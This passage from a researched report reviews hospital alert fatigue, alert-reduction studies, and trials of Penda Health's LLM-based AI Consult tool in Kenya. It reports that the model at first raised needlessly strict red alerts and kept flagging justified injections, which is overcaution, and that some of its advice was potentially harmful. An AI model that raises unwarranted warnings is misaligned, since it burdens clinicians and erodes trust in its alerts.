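The alert goes to one named doctor, because nobody takes responsibility for alerts sent to a team. The doctor can use "Pass on" to send it to a named colleague. If nobody answers within a few minutes, it moves to the next person on the list, which also partly protects against errors in the record of who is on duty. The alert can interrupt the doctor because the danger is serious, but it first waits up to five minutes for the doctor to close the current chart, following Lou and colleagues' suggestion to hold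 messages until a natural break. The five-minute limit is a guess. A patient who is collapsing needs a faster route than this alert, which comes from a model that predicts a day ahead.

If a doctor has already ordered tests or treatment for the problem, the alert becomes a passive flag, as the Boston clinicians wanted for sepsis. It should interrupt again if the patient gets worse. Removing it altogether would be risky, because other staff might take its absence as reassurance.

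At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a doctor can read 80 words in 20 seconds but has no time left to think about them. The second layer therefore uses four small charts and two short lines of text. It shows each value next to its normal range, as in the catalogue, so the doctor does not have to open the laboratory and vital-signs screens. The line about missing data follows the FDA's advice. If nobody has measured the patient's blood pressure since the morning, the doctor should know before trusting the score.

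The risk appears as a comparison because either number alone could mislead. "20 in 100" sounds like a reason to ignore the alert, while "ten times the average risk" sounds like an emergency. Vicente and Matute's participants made fewer errors when they knew how often the software was wrong, but their software was right most of the time. When an alert is usually false, telling doctors so might encourage them to dismiss it, so this line in particular needs a trial.

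This layer opens automatically with the first, just below it, because a doctor persuaded by the short message would have little reason to ask for more. The drawback is a busier screen for a reader who has only two seconds.

**Two minutes.** The third layer opens on request, for a doctor who doubts the alert or cannot decide what to do. It includes material that the model did not use, such as a nursing note about a panic attack, which might offer another explanation for the same numbers. Putting the notes and charts on the same timeline makes them easier to compare. AICare's graphs similarly helped senior clinicians question its predictions.

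The list of common false alerts is a mild version of the "judicial" design, which gave clinicians evidence on both sides. The list should come from reviews of the hospital's past alerts, not from a language model's unchecked arguments about each patient.

The design leaves out a tool in Sheng and colleagues' catalogue that lets clinicians change an input and see how the prediction changes. Sheng and colleagues warn that changing blood pressure while heart rate stays fixed can give a false result, because the two tend to change together. Here the tool would also show that turning down the oxygen lowers the score. The design also does not ask doctors for their own estimate first, because some clinicians wanted an exception for emergencies.

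A doctor who reads only the first layer has not reviewed the model's recommendation. The doctor can decide in two seconds whether to go to the bedside, where the review takes place. In a safety case, the first layer should count as a way of getting somebody to the patient, not as the doctor's independent check of the software.

A doctor responsible for 20 of the 1,000 patients would receive one or two of these alerts a day, which would take about three minutes to read even at two minutes each. If 30 other departments each added a warning that came as often and took as long to read, the doctor would need more than an hour and a half a day to read them all properly.

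## Alert-reduction studies: what happens when alerts are removed, ranked or filtered

Hospitals often respond to a heavy alert load by cutting alerts. Of the 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, 18 examined ways to reduce alert fatigue. Common approaches were limiting alerts to severe or clinically relevant interactions and using patient data, such as laboratory results, to decide whether a warning applies.

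Cutting alerts can make clinicians look more attentive than they are. Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts and clinicians act on 100 of them, an acceptance rate of 10%. If the hospital removes 500 alerts that everyone was dismissing, the rate doubles to 20% although nobody has changed what they do. The number of alerts clinicians act on is a better test. A rise from 100 to 120 probably means they are responding better to the alerts that remain, while a fall to 80 may mean the hospital removed some useful ones.

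### Repairing alerts that misfire

An alert malfunctions when faulty logic, outdated content or a change in clinical routine makes it appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) searched for such alerts at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its hospitals had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

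Eight of the 11 alerts had steadily high override rates. The researchers showed these to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who blamed poor design for three, overlapping work for one and regulatory requirements for four. The most frequent alert warned doctors that nobody had verified the medicines a patient took at home. Users overrode it 99% of the time, partly because it appeared whenever a doctor started the task before the pharmacist had finished. The software could delay the alert until the pharmacist finishes. The four regulatory alerts are harder to fix because the hospital believes it has to show them.

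The other three alerts had increased suddenly. One warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19, but technical staff found no fault in the program. Many of the alerts went to bedside nurses, who thought monitoring isolation was the infection control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to that team instead, but gave no figures for what happened afterwards.

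### Retiring and rewriting the busiest alerts

Some alerts are not worth refining. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reviewed past overrides and recommended refining 14 alerts and turning off four. Its authors expected these changes to remove 32% of irrelevant alerts, but this forecast doesn't show how clinicians would respond to the remaining alerts.

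*A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* (2024) reports results from before and after a redesign of nurses' alerts at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. A nurse who specialised in clinical software led the work, with help from a doctor and a human factors engineer. They started with four frequent alerts that made up 43% of the interruptive alerts nurses received. They cut long text, put the action the nurse should take at the start of each line, and moved some alerts so that they appeared at the relevant step instead of when the chart was opened. Then they asked nurses on the wards to think aloud while trying the new versions.

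| | Alerts a month | Share acted on | Alerts acted on a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2022 | 88,710 | 7.9% | about 7,000 |
| July–December 2022 | 51,474 | 16.0% | about 8,200 |
| January–June 2023 | 37,160 | not given | not given |

The paper's abstract reports a 58% fall between the first two periods, but these counts give 42%. The fall reached 58% only in early 2023.

The action rate doubled partly because nurses no longer saw alerts they had been dismissing. But they also acted on about 18% more alerts in total, despite seeing far fewer, so the smaller denominator does not fully explain the higher rate. Nurses may have been less fatigued, or the rewritten alerts may have been easier to act on. The number of patients may also have changed.

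The work took about 74 hours, and the team estimates that it saved nurses 83 hours a month, assuming eight seconds per alert. Duke's clinicians closed most hospital alerts within three seconds. At three seconds per alert, the saving would be about 31 hours a month, and the total saved would still exceed the 74 hours of work within three months.

### Ranking by severity

Drug-interaction software usually grades each warning by severity, so a hospital can show only the most serious ones. This filtering depends on accurate grades. Prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88% of the alerts graded "very severe", and pharmacists seldom disagreed with the overrides.

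A Dutch trial tested drug interaction alerts limited to a list of high-risk combinations chosen for intensive care. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues note in the trial's protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, that 46% to 90% of intensive care patients are exposed to potential interactions, about twice the rate on general wards. Nine units switched to the shorter list in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. Researchers could then compare units that had switched with units that had not yet done so, which helps separate the effect of the new alerts from other changes over the year.

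*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024) reports that staff also monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

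This is among the strongest evidence for showing fewer alerts, but only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a short list of good ones, so the 12% combines the effect of removing irrelevant alerts with the effect of adding relevant ones. Also, the main outcome was the number of risky combinations patients received, not the number of patients harmed.

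The unadjusted averages fell by much more, from 35.6 to 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, or 26%. Adjusting for differences between units and patients removed more than half of that apparent improvement. A hospital that compares its own unadjusted averages before and after a change could easily overestimate the benefit.

### Replacing pop-ups with passive flags

The Atlanta hospital once used a pop-up to remind staff which patients had a cardiac shunt, in which blood takes an unusual route through the heart. It appeared about 12,000 times a month. Staff replaced most of these pop-ups with passive displays, which cut the interruptions by 99%. The team reports that this did not make anyone less aware of the patients' condition. A passive display suits this kind of information because clinicians need to know it throughout their shift and don't have to act on it at any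 single moment.

Passive flags work less well when the clinician has to do something. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded far more to pop-up alerts about helping patients stop smoking than to passive ones, and so advised against turning the pop-ups off. Postponing a pop-up did not save time, partly because it came back later. The authors suggest waiting longer before showing it again, or showing it at most two or three times per visit.

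A 2026 study of antibiotics for sinus infections, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, also supports interruptive alerts. At first the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but showed nothing. After the alert became a pop-up, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it. Other supportive care changed little (66% before and 71% after), so a general improvement in sinusitis care is a less likely explanation. But the study compared a pop-up with no alert, and a well-placed, non-interruptive flag might also have helped.

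Making alerts passive spares doctors interruptions but does not make the alerts more accurate. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers checked a system of passive medication alerts against patients' records and judged only 7.3% of the alerts clinically appropriate. When doctors responded wrongly, the alert was nearly twice as likely to be appropriate as inappropriate, so their most common mistake was ignoring a good warning.

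### Suppressing allergy alerts for tolerated drugs

An allergy alert is often unnecessary if the patient has already taken the drug safely. The software can check for this by searching the record for earlier doses. Masud and colleagues estimated that a rule based on this check could suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts at their Alabama hospital, but they did not try it in practice.

| | Patient had received the drug before | No earlier dose on record |
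|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 71,357 | 30,135 |
| Alerts that prescribers accepted | 718 | 356 |

The rule would remove 70% of the alerts, including 67% of the ones that prescribers accepted, so the acceptance rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%. Although these figures make the rule look bad, it may be a good one when judged by the patients' histories, because in some of those 718 acceptances doctors could have abandoned a harmless drug after a false warning. In others, they could have known about a real reaction. Only a chart review would distinguish these cases.

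The narrower version of the rule, which counts only doses the patient received after staff recorded the allergy, is safer. An earlier dose may have caused the allergic reaction, so treating it as proof of tolerance could be dangerous. The narrower rule would still remove 52% of the alerts.

Pausing an alert is more cautious than suppressing it permanently, because the warning returns in case the patient's health or other medicines have changed. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings about painkillers that some patients break down slowly because of their genes. Clinicians became more likely to override with each additional alert, but more likely to accept one if over 409 days had passed since the last prescription. The authors suggest letting clinicians "snooze" the warning for a year.

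### A filter that predicts dismissals

Writing a rule for every unnecessary alert takes a long time. A faster approach is to use machine learning to predict from past responses which alerts clinicians will dismiss, and then hide those alerts. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of a filter that Liu's team built earlier from 3.5 million medication alerts.

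The team labelled each alert as accepted or not accepted by the user. They trained several models to estimate the chance of acceptance from hundreds of facts about the patient, the clinician and the order. Doctors and pharmacists agreed that the filter should hide fewer than 1% of the alerts that users would have accepted. To meet this limit with the best model, the filter would show only alerts with an estimated chance of acceptance of at least 6%.

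The filter hid 294,871 (54.1%) of the alerts that the model had not seen in training. Users had accepted 430 of the hidden alerts. The other counts can be estimated roughly from the published percentages.

| | Users had accepted | Users had not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Filter would hide | 430 | about 294,400 |
| Filter would show | about 48,000 | about 202,000 |

Users had accepted fewer than one in 600 of the hidden alerts. With more than half the alerts gone, the acceptance rate among the rest would rise from 9% to about 19%, so users would still dismiss about four out of five. This increase is again only a calculation, because the team applied the filter to old data and no clinician's behaviour changed.

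The filter's main weakness is that it is trained on which alerts clinicians accepted, and these may differ from the ones they should have accepted. At the rates Cho and colleagues found in outpatients, clinicians would override 782 of every 1,000 warnings about drugs that can harm weak kidneys, about 552 of them wrongly. A filter that predicted every response perfectly would hide all 782, including the roughly 552 valid warnings. Its measured error rate would still be zero, because it would have hidden nothing that clinicians would have accepted.

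Hiding alerts also makes it harder to discover that a filter has removed a useful one. If clinicians never see a kidney warning, they cannot start to accept it, so the filter gets no new evidence that the warning matters. Masud and colleagues also warn that learning from users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. One of the Boston doctors whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted to see only the alerts that he or she had judged useful. A personal filter would have the same problem, but it would repeat one doctor's errors of judgment rather than a whole hospital's.

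A hospital could reduce the danger by training the filter on experts' chart reviews instead of on clicks, though reviews are expensive and a few hundred may not be enough. It could also keep showing a small random sample of the alerts the filter would hide and have experts check them.

Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies that used AI to improve hospital medication alerts. The reported reductions in alerts ranged from 14% to 90%, but only two of the systems were in clinical use, and none of the studies tested its model on data from elsewhere.

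MedAware, a commercial program, looks for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. At an Israeli hospital, it raised alerts equal to 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the older software. Doctors changed their treatment after 43% of MedAware's alerts and 5.3% of the older software's. But because MedAware raised so few alerts, it prompted only about two changes per 1,000 prescriptions, compared with about 20 for the older software. Replacing the older software with MedAware could therefore have lost most of the changes the older alerts prompted. The hospital ran both, and 60% of MedAware's alerts came from monitoring patients after the prescription, which the older software did not do.

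The other system, for children's outpatient prescriptions in Korea, cut alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month. It detected 81% of prescribing errors.

### Using AI to suggest better rules

Liu and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to propose changes to the alerts' rules and left people to decide which to adopt, whereas a filter may hide alerts for reasons that nobody can inspect. They trained a model on three million alerts from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and used three explanation methods to turn its predictions into if-then statements. A statement qualified only if users had accepted fewer than 2% of the alerts it covered and it passed other tests.

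For example, one alert warned against giving anti-inflammatory painkillers to pregnant patients. Analysis with the model showed that clinicians rarely accepted it on the postpartum ward, where patients had already given birth. The resulting suggestion was to stop showing the alert there, which Vanderbilt had independently done in August 2020.

The method produced 1,727 suggestions. The researchers classed 96 as helpful, because 76 at least partly matched changes that staff had already made and clinicians endorsed another 20. Together, these 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts. They applied to 18 different alerts, but two of those would have accounted for about 92% of the reduction. One asked staff to confirm that a patient had reached their bed, and the other concerned incomplete lists of home medicines.

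Readable suggestions let people catch the mistakes that a hidden filter would make. One suggestion was to stop showing a critical alert about suicidal patients to staff from a psychiatric consultation department, because they seldom accepted it. Clinicians rejected this because the department a provider logs in from has no bearing on whether the patient is in danger, and they thought the staff might need training instead. Another suggestion was to stop reminders to weigh children at a hospital mainly for adults, where low acceptance may also have meant that staff needed training.

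Language models can help with other parts of this work. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used one to summarise the comments that clinicians write when they override alerts. Unlike clicks, these comments can explain what was wrong with an alert. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked several models, most of them now old, to write rules for sorting patients by urgency, hoping to shorten the slow exchange of drafts between clinicians and programmers. Rules that a model writes from medical knowledge don't reflect the habits in a hospital's click data, but somebody still has to check them.

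### What before-and-after comparisons can show

Most alert-reduction projects compare the periods before and after a change at a single hospital. Turning off alerts always reduces their number, so the comparison is useful only for what else changed. Teams also tend to choose alerts when they are most troublesome, and these might have improved anyway. The isolation alert at Mayo Clinic, for example, might have become less frequent without any repair as staff got used to the new masking policy. In a before-and-after study, that drop would have looked like an effect of the repair.

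An interrupted time series is stronger than comparing two averages. Researchers plot many measurements before the change, project the trend forward, and check whether later results depart from it. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) used this method to follow prescribing after a hospital reduced particular alerts. Researchers using it can still mistake the effect of another change made in the same month for the effect of removing alerts.

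Evidence about harm is much scarcer. The Atlanta team tracked the intended result of three of its alerts, such as whether nurses completed the task, but acknowledged that it could not measure every related patient outcome. A better response to alerts also does not guarantee better care. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, reported a benefit to prescribing, but in one, surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses around heart surgery.

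A trial of bed alarms shows that researchers can properly test the effect of removing alerts. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* randomised wards to cut back their use of these alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up, and counted falls. Reducing the alarms was no worse than usual care, within a margin set in advance, but whether wards could safely eliminate them remained uncertain. The alarms are physical devices rather than decision support, but a hospital group could test the removal of a drug alert in the same way. It would need a great many patients because serious drug injuries are rare.

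It is also unclear how long reductions last. In Atlanta the number of alerts was still falling a year after the main changes began, which is encouraging but covers only one hospital. Managers at the Boston hospital were reluctant to add new alerts but rarely changed or retired old ones. If new alerts are never retired, even slow additions will eventually undo a one-off clean-up.

### Mandatory stops

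A hospital may want to make alerts for a few dangers impossible to dismiss. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which the clinician can acknowledge and pass, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. Some hard stops let the clinician continue after a substantial extra step, such as calling a pharmacist. The terms vary, however, and in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing, which could mean only ticking a box.

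Hard stops block an order outright, so they don't depend on clinicians' attention as warnings do. The case for them rests on the evidence about overrides. If clinicians dismiss nearly all drug warnings, including those about life-threatening reactions, a warning may not stop a lethal order. Hard stops make most sense for orders that are almost never right, such as a spinal injection of a cancer drug that is fatal when given that way. They also need to be rare, or clinicians will spend too much time on the phone to the pharmacy.

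Some patients may need a dangerous treatment anyway, so a severe hazard alone doesn't justify a block. The 2025 review describes a trial of a near-hard stop against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The block delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, and the trial ended early. An ordinary warning would have let their doctors accept the bleeding risk and watch for it.

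Clinicians may also work around a hard stop. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes workarounds as routines that users invent when the software gets in the way of their work. They arise when goals conflict, a bottleneck blocks the task and the user sees another way to do it. A hard stop easily creates the first two conditions. A doctor might enter a false diagnosis that satisfies the software, or give the order by telephone, and the record would then also be wrong.

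Clinicians could bypass even the sinusitis pop-up, and they did so 58 times. In 47 of those cases the prescription was not the best one, mostly because the course was the wrong length. Removing the bypass might have corrected many of those 47 prescriptions, but it would also have obstructed the other 11.

A pre-filled default can sometimes steer prescribers without blocking them. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions, some hospitals pre-filled their order forms with the equivalent of three, five or seven days' supply. A hurried doctor who changes nothing prescribes a short course, but doctors can still edit the amount when they have a reason to.

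A hard stop blocks overrides by design, so a hospital that uses one will have an override rate at or near zero whether or not patients are safer. To assess safety, staff would need to measure how long patients wait for treatment after an order is blocked, and check whether the forbidden drugs are reaching patients by another route.

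## Field trials in primary care: AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult, a program built on a language model, uses soft stops rather than hard stops for its most serious warnings. It runs at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that provides primary and urgent care day and night. Penda and outside researchers have published the program's design, how clinicians responded to it, and patients' outcomes. It is rare for all three to be published for clinical software.

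Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship but is not a doctor. In 2019 and 2020 Penda gave its clinical officers rule-based reminders for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that compliance with guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the same time. But the rules covered few of the problems patients brought in, and clinicians still made many mistakes in history-taking and diagnosis.

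### The first version: advice on request

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024 as a button in the electronic record. The clinician pressed it and chose a type of reply, such as a long "comprehensive" review, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. The program sent the visit notes, without the patient's name, to the model and displayed the answer.

In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found from the system's logs that clinicians used AI Consult in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. Korom and colleagues put adoption at about 60% of visits. They do not explain the figure, but it may come from the months after October 2024, when use was probably still rising.

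Obong'o and colleagues used interviews and group discussions with 42 staff to find out why clinicians did not always ask AI Consult for a second opinion. Clinicians first decided whether a case needed one, and many did not ask if the case looked familiar. One compared the program to a calculator, which is slower than working out one plus one in your head. But a clinician who has confidently made a mistake also thinks the case is simple, so Obong'o and colleagues recommend that later versions not wait for a request.

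The internet connection also failed often, and the model sometimes suggested drugs that were not sold in Kenya or misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Clinicians preferred short answers, choosing the summary for 61% of requests and the comprehensive review for 15%. Their ratings did not reflect these problems, since 99.5% of the answers they rated got a thumbs up.

Clinicians often made no changes even after asking for advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had doctors review 1,469 consultations in which the clinician had requested the comprehensive reply. The doctors found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' original notes, most often an unsuitable medicine or a serious diagnosis the clinician had not considered. The model entirely or mostly addressed the clinical issues in 97% of cases,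 but clinicians made no changes in response to 62% of the replies. The advice reduced the risk in 118 cases, about a fifth of those with a concern.

The doctors also judged that 115 of the replies (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly, or 58% in total. They seem to have followed this advice more readily than they corrected their own risky decisions. The comparison is rough, because the doctors thought many of the original concerns were unlikely to lead to harm, and a busy clinician might reasonably leave those alone. A follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

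Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 consultations and rated none of the replies unsafe. At the rate in the later review, they would have found about eight. The staff may have been more lenient, or their sample may have included more of the shorter replies.

### The second version: a check at every step

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Whenever the clinician types in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and then leaves it, the record system sends the model everything written so far. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider.

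| Colour | Meaning | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

A yellow alert is therefore passive, while a red alert is interruptive. In Penda's published example, a red alert prompted a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The clinician could instead have acknowledged the alert and prescribed the antibiotic anyway.

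The model grades the severity of each problem for the particular patient, whereas drug-interaction software usually takes its grades from a fixed list. Penda's staff guide the grading by writing instructions and giving the model examples of what should count as red, yellow or green at each step; there is no numerical threshold to adjust. The instructions also summarise local guidelines and describe what the clinics can offer.

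During the 2025 study, AI Consult gave about 155,000 responses across about 20,600 visits, or seven to eight per visit. If each had been a pop-up, a clinician seeing 30 patients a day would have had to close more than 200 a day. Most of the design work went into deciding which responses should interrupt the clinician and when.

### Faults that appeared in use

Penda first considered checking the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In tests this was too late, because the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient by then and it was awkward to take it back. Checking as the clinician leaves each field gives the advice earlier, when the plan is easier to change.

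This could cause a loop of red alerts. If a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes when a red alert appeared about the previous step, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field, so the program sent the unfinished notes to the model. The model found things missing and returned another red alert, and acknowledging that alert started another check. Engineers fixed the problem by no longer running a new check when a clinician acknowledged an alert.

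The early thresholds were also too strict. The model raised red alerts when a patient's history lacked details that were reasonable to ask about but went far beyond what Penda's clinicians normally recorded. Penda relaxed the standard for histories to limit alert fatigue. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

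At first, the program showed nothing when an entry was satisfactory. Clinicians could not tell whether it had finished or was about to flag a problem, so they lost time waiting even when their entries were fine. The green tick removed this delay.

Penda's staff found some problems only after the launch, when they sat with clinicians at every clinic. Many simultaneous requests had slowed the program so much that advice arrived after the clinician had moved on. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had already chosen OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that is now old, partly because it answered quickly. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, when even instant advice would have come too late. No change to the software could fix that, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

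In a survey at the end of the study, clinicians still complained of alert fatigue and recommendations that kept changing. One got red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting too much to keep medicine down.

### Visits "left in red"

Penda needed a way to tell whether clinicians were acting on the red alerts, because a click on the pop-up shows only that somebody closed it. If the clinician changes the entry, the model checks it again, and the colour should improve. Penda therefore measured the share of visits in which the last check of any category was still red, and called this the "left in red" rate.

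For comparison, Penda ran the program in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access. The model checked their notes in the same way and the system stored the colours, but nothing appeared on the screen. This gave a "left in red" rate for clinicians who had never seen an alert. Most studies of alerts lack this comparison, so they cannot show how many problems clinicians would have corrected unprompted.

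In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the alerts were making hardly any difference. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and began what it calls "active deployment". Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had helped. Each clinician with access also received their own "left in red" rate and their decile rank among colleagues, and many were surprised by where they ranked.

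The rate among clinicians with access then fell to 20%, while the rate in shadow mode stayed at 40%. Engineers had also just made the program faster and more reliable, so the drop cannot be credited to coaching alone. The best-performing tenth of clinicians reduced their rate to zero, but the rate among the worst-performing tenth rose again towards the end.

Clinicians with access also triggered fewer red alerts on the first check. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with access and stayed at 45% to 50% in shadow mode. This 10-to-15-point difference accounts for at least half of the 20-point gap in the final rates. Korom and colleagues conclude that the program was teaching clinicians to avoid common mistakes. It could also have taught them to write notes that drew fewer red alerts, whether or not they made fewer mistakes.

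Using the left in red rate as a target also penalizes clinicians who correctly reject a mistaken alert, because the visit stays in red and they drop in the rankings. They would rise by giving in to the alert. Penda's system therefore rewarded agreement with the software, even when independent review required disagreement.

To find out whether the colours meant anything, Korom and colleagues compared them with the errors that doctors found in the same records.

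| Records with an error in | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Worse colours were associated with more errors for everything except tests. But the doctors found an error in a third of the treatment plans that the model had rated green. The tick was meant to show clinicians that they could stop waiting, but some may think it means the plan is right.

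### The 39,849-visit study

Korom and colleagues studied the rollout from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the program, and the analysis covers 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. OpenAI, whose model the program uses, funded the study, and its staff co-wrote the paper and took part in the analysis. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the published counts for the two groups add up to 39,579.

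The results on errors come from a much smaller sample of 5,666 records. A panel of 108 doctors, selected by OpenAI, rated these without knowing which clinicians had used the program. In the main period, after the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) and 32% fewer history-taking errors in the group with access.

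These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the program prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%. These rates are very high, even for overstretched clinics. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary on the study, warns that the high starting rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

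The doctors also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, not create one. A more serious concern is that the doctors saw only the notes, and clinicians with access to AI Consult wrote longer ones, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. A clinician who asked the right question but did not write down the answer would look careless, and a program that prompts for fuller notes would make that clinician look better without changing the care.

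In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the program, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later reduction therefore reflects the software combined with coaching, peer comparison and technical repairs. Another clinic that installed the same program without this support would probably see a smaller reduction.

Clinicians with access to AI Consult also spent longer on visits, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. The difference was largest in visits with many checks, which suggests that the clinicians spent the extra time dealing with the advice.

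In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they had not improved, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the quality of their treatment. Those who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had been given the antibiotics they came for.

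Penda investigated 12 safety reports from the period and found none in which the program's advice had caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the shadow group, so the model's red alerts were not shown. The other was a baby with low oxygen, seen during the first weeks. The model had advised giving oxygen, but red alerts were not yet appearing reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

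### The randomised trial

A smaller but more rigorous test of the tool's effect on patients' health followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a 2025 trial at all 16 clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study.

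Research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was "treatment failure", which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who did not know each patient's group decided which cases qualified.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the program, which seems surprising because treatment failure was slightly more common in the AI group.

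The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, control clinicians saw 585 patients and AI clinicians saw 90, while at Zimmerman control clinicians saw 401 and AI clinicians saw 1,088. Suppose 1% of control patients have treatment failures at an easy clinic and 4% at a hard one, and the program cuts both rates by a quarter. If the AI clinicians see most of their patients at the hard clinic, their overall failure rate can still be higher. The adjustment for clinic and clinician corrects for this.

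Even after adjustment, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for software that clinicians could ignore. They estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as hospital admission or death would require more than 100,000 patients.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, an expert panel of doctors rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But the groups did not clearly differ in correct use of antibiotics, unnecessary malaria drugs or treatment for high blood pressure. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

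Several features of the trial may have made the program look less useful than it is. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, for whom a red alert might matter most. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some control clinicians may already have learned from the program. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to encourage its use, although in the earlier study the program had achieved little until Penda pressed clinicians to act on it.

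### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. It rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% mostly so, for a total of 91.8%. By comparison, reviewers judged only 7.3% of the medication alerts in the previous section appropriate. Yet clinicians fully followed just 19.5% of the red-alert advice, partly followed 57.3%, and did not follow 23.2%.

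The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified, but the trial's flow diagram suggests that the clinicians were not ignoring the alerts.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
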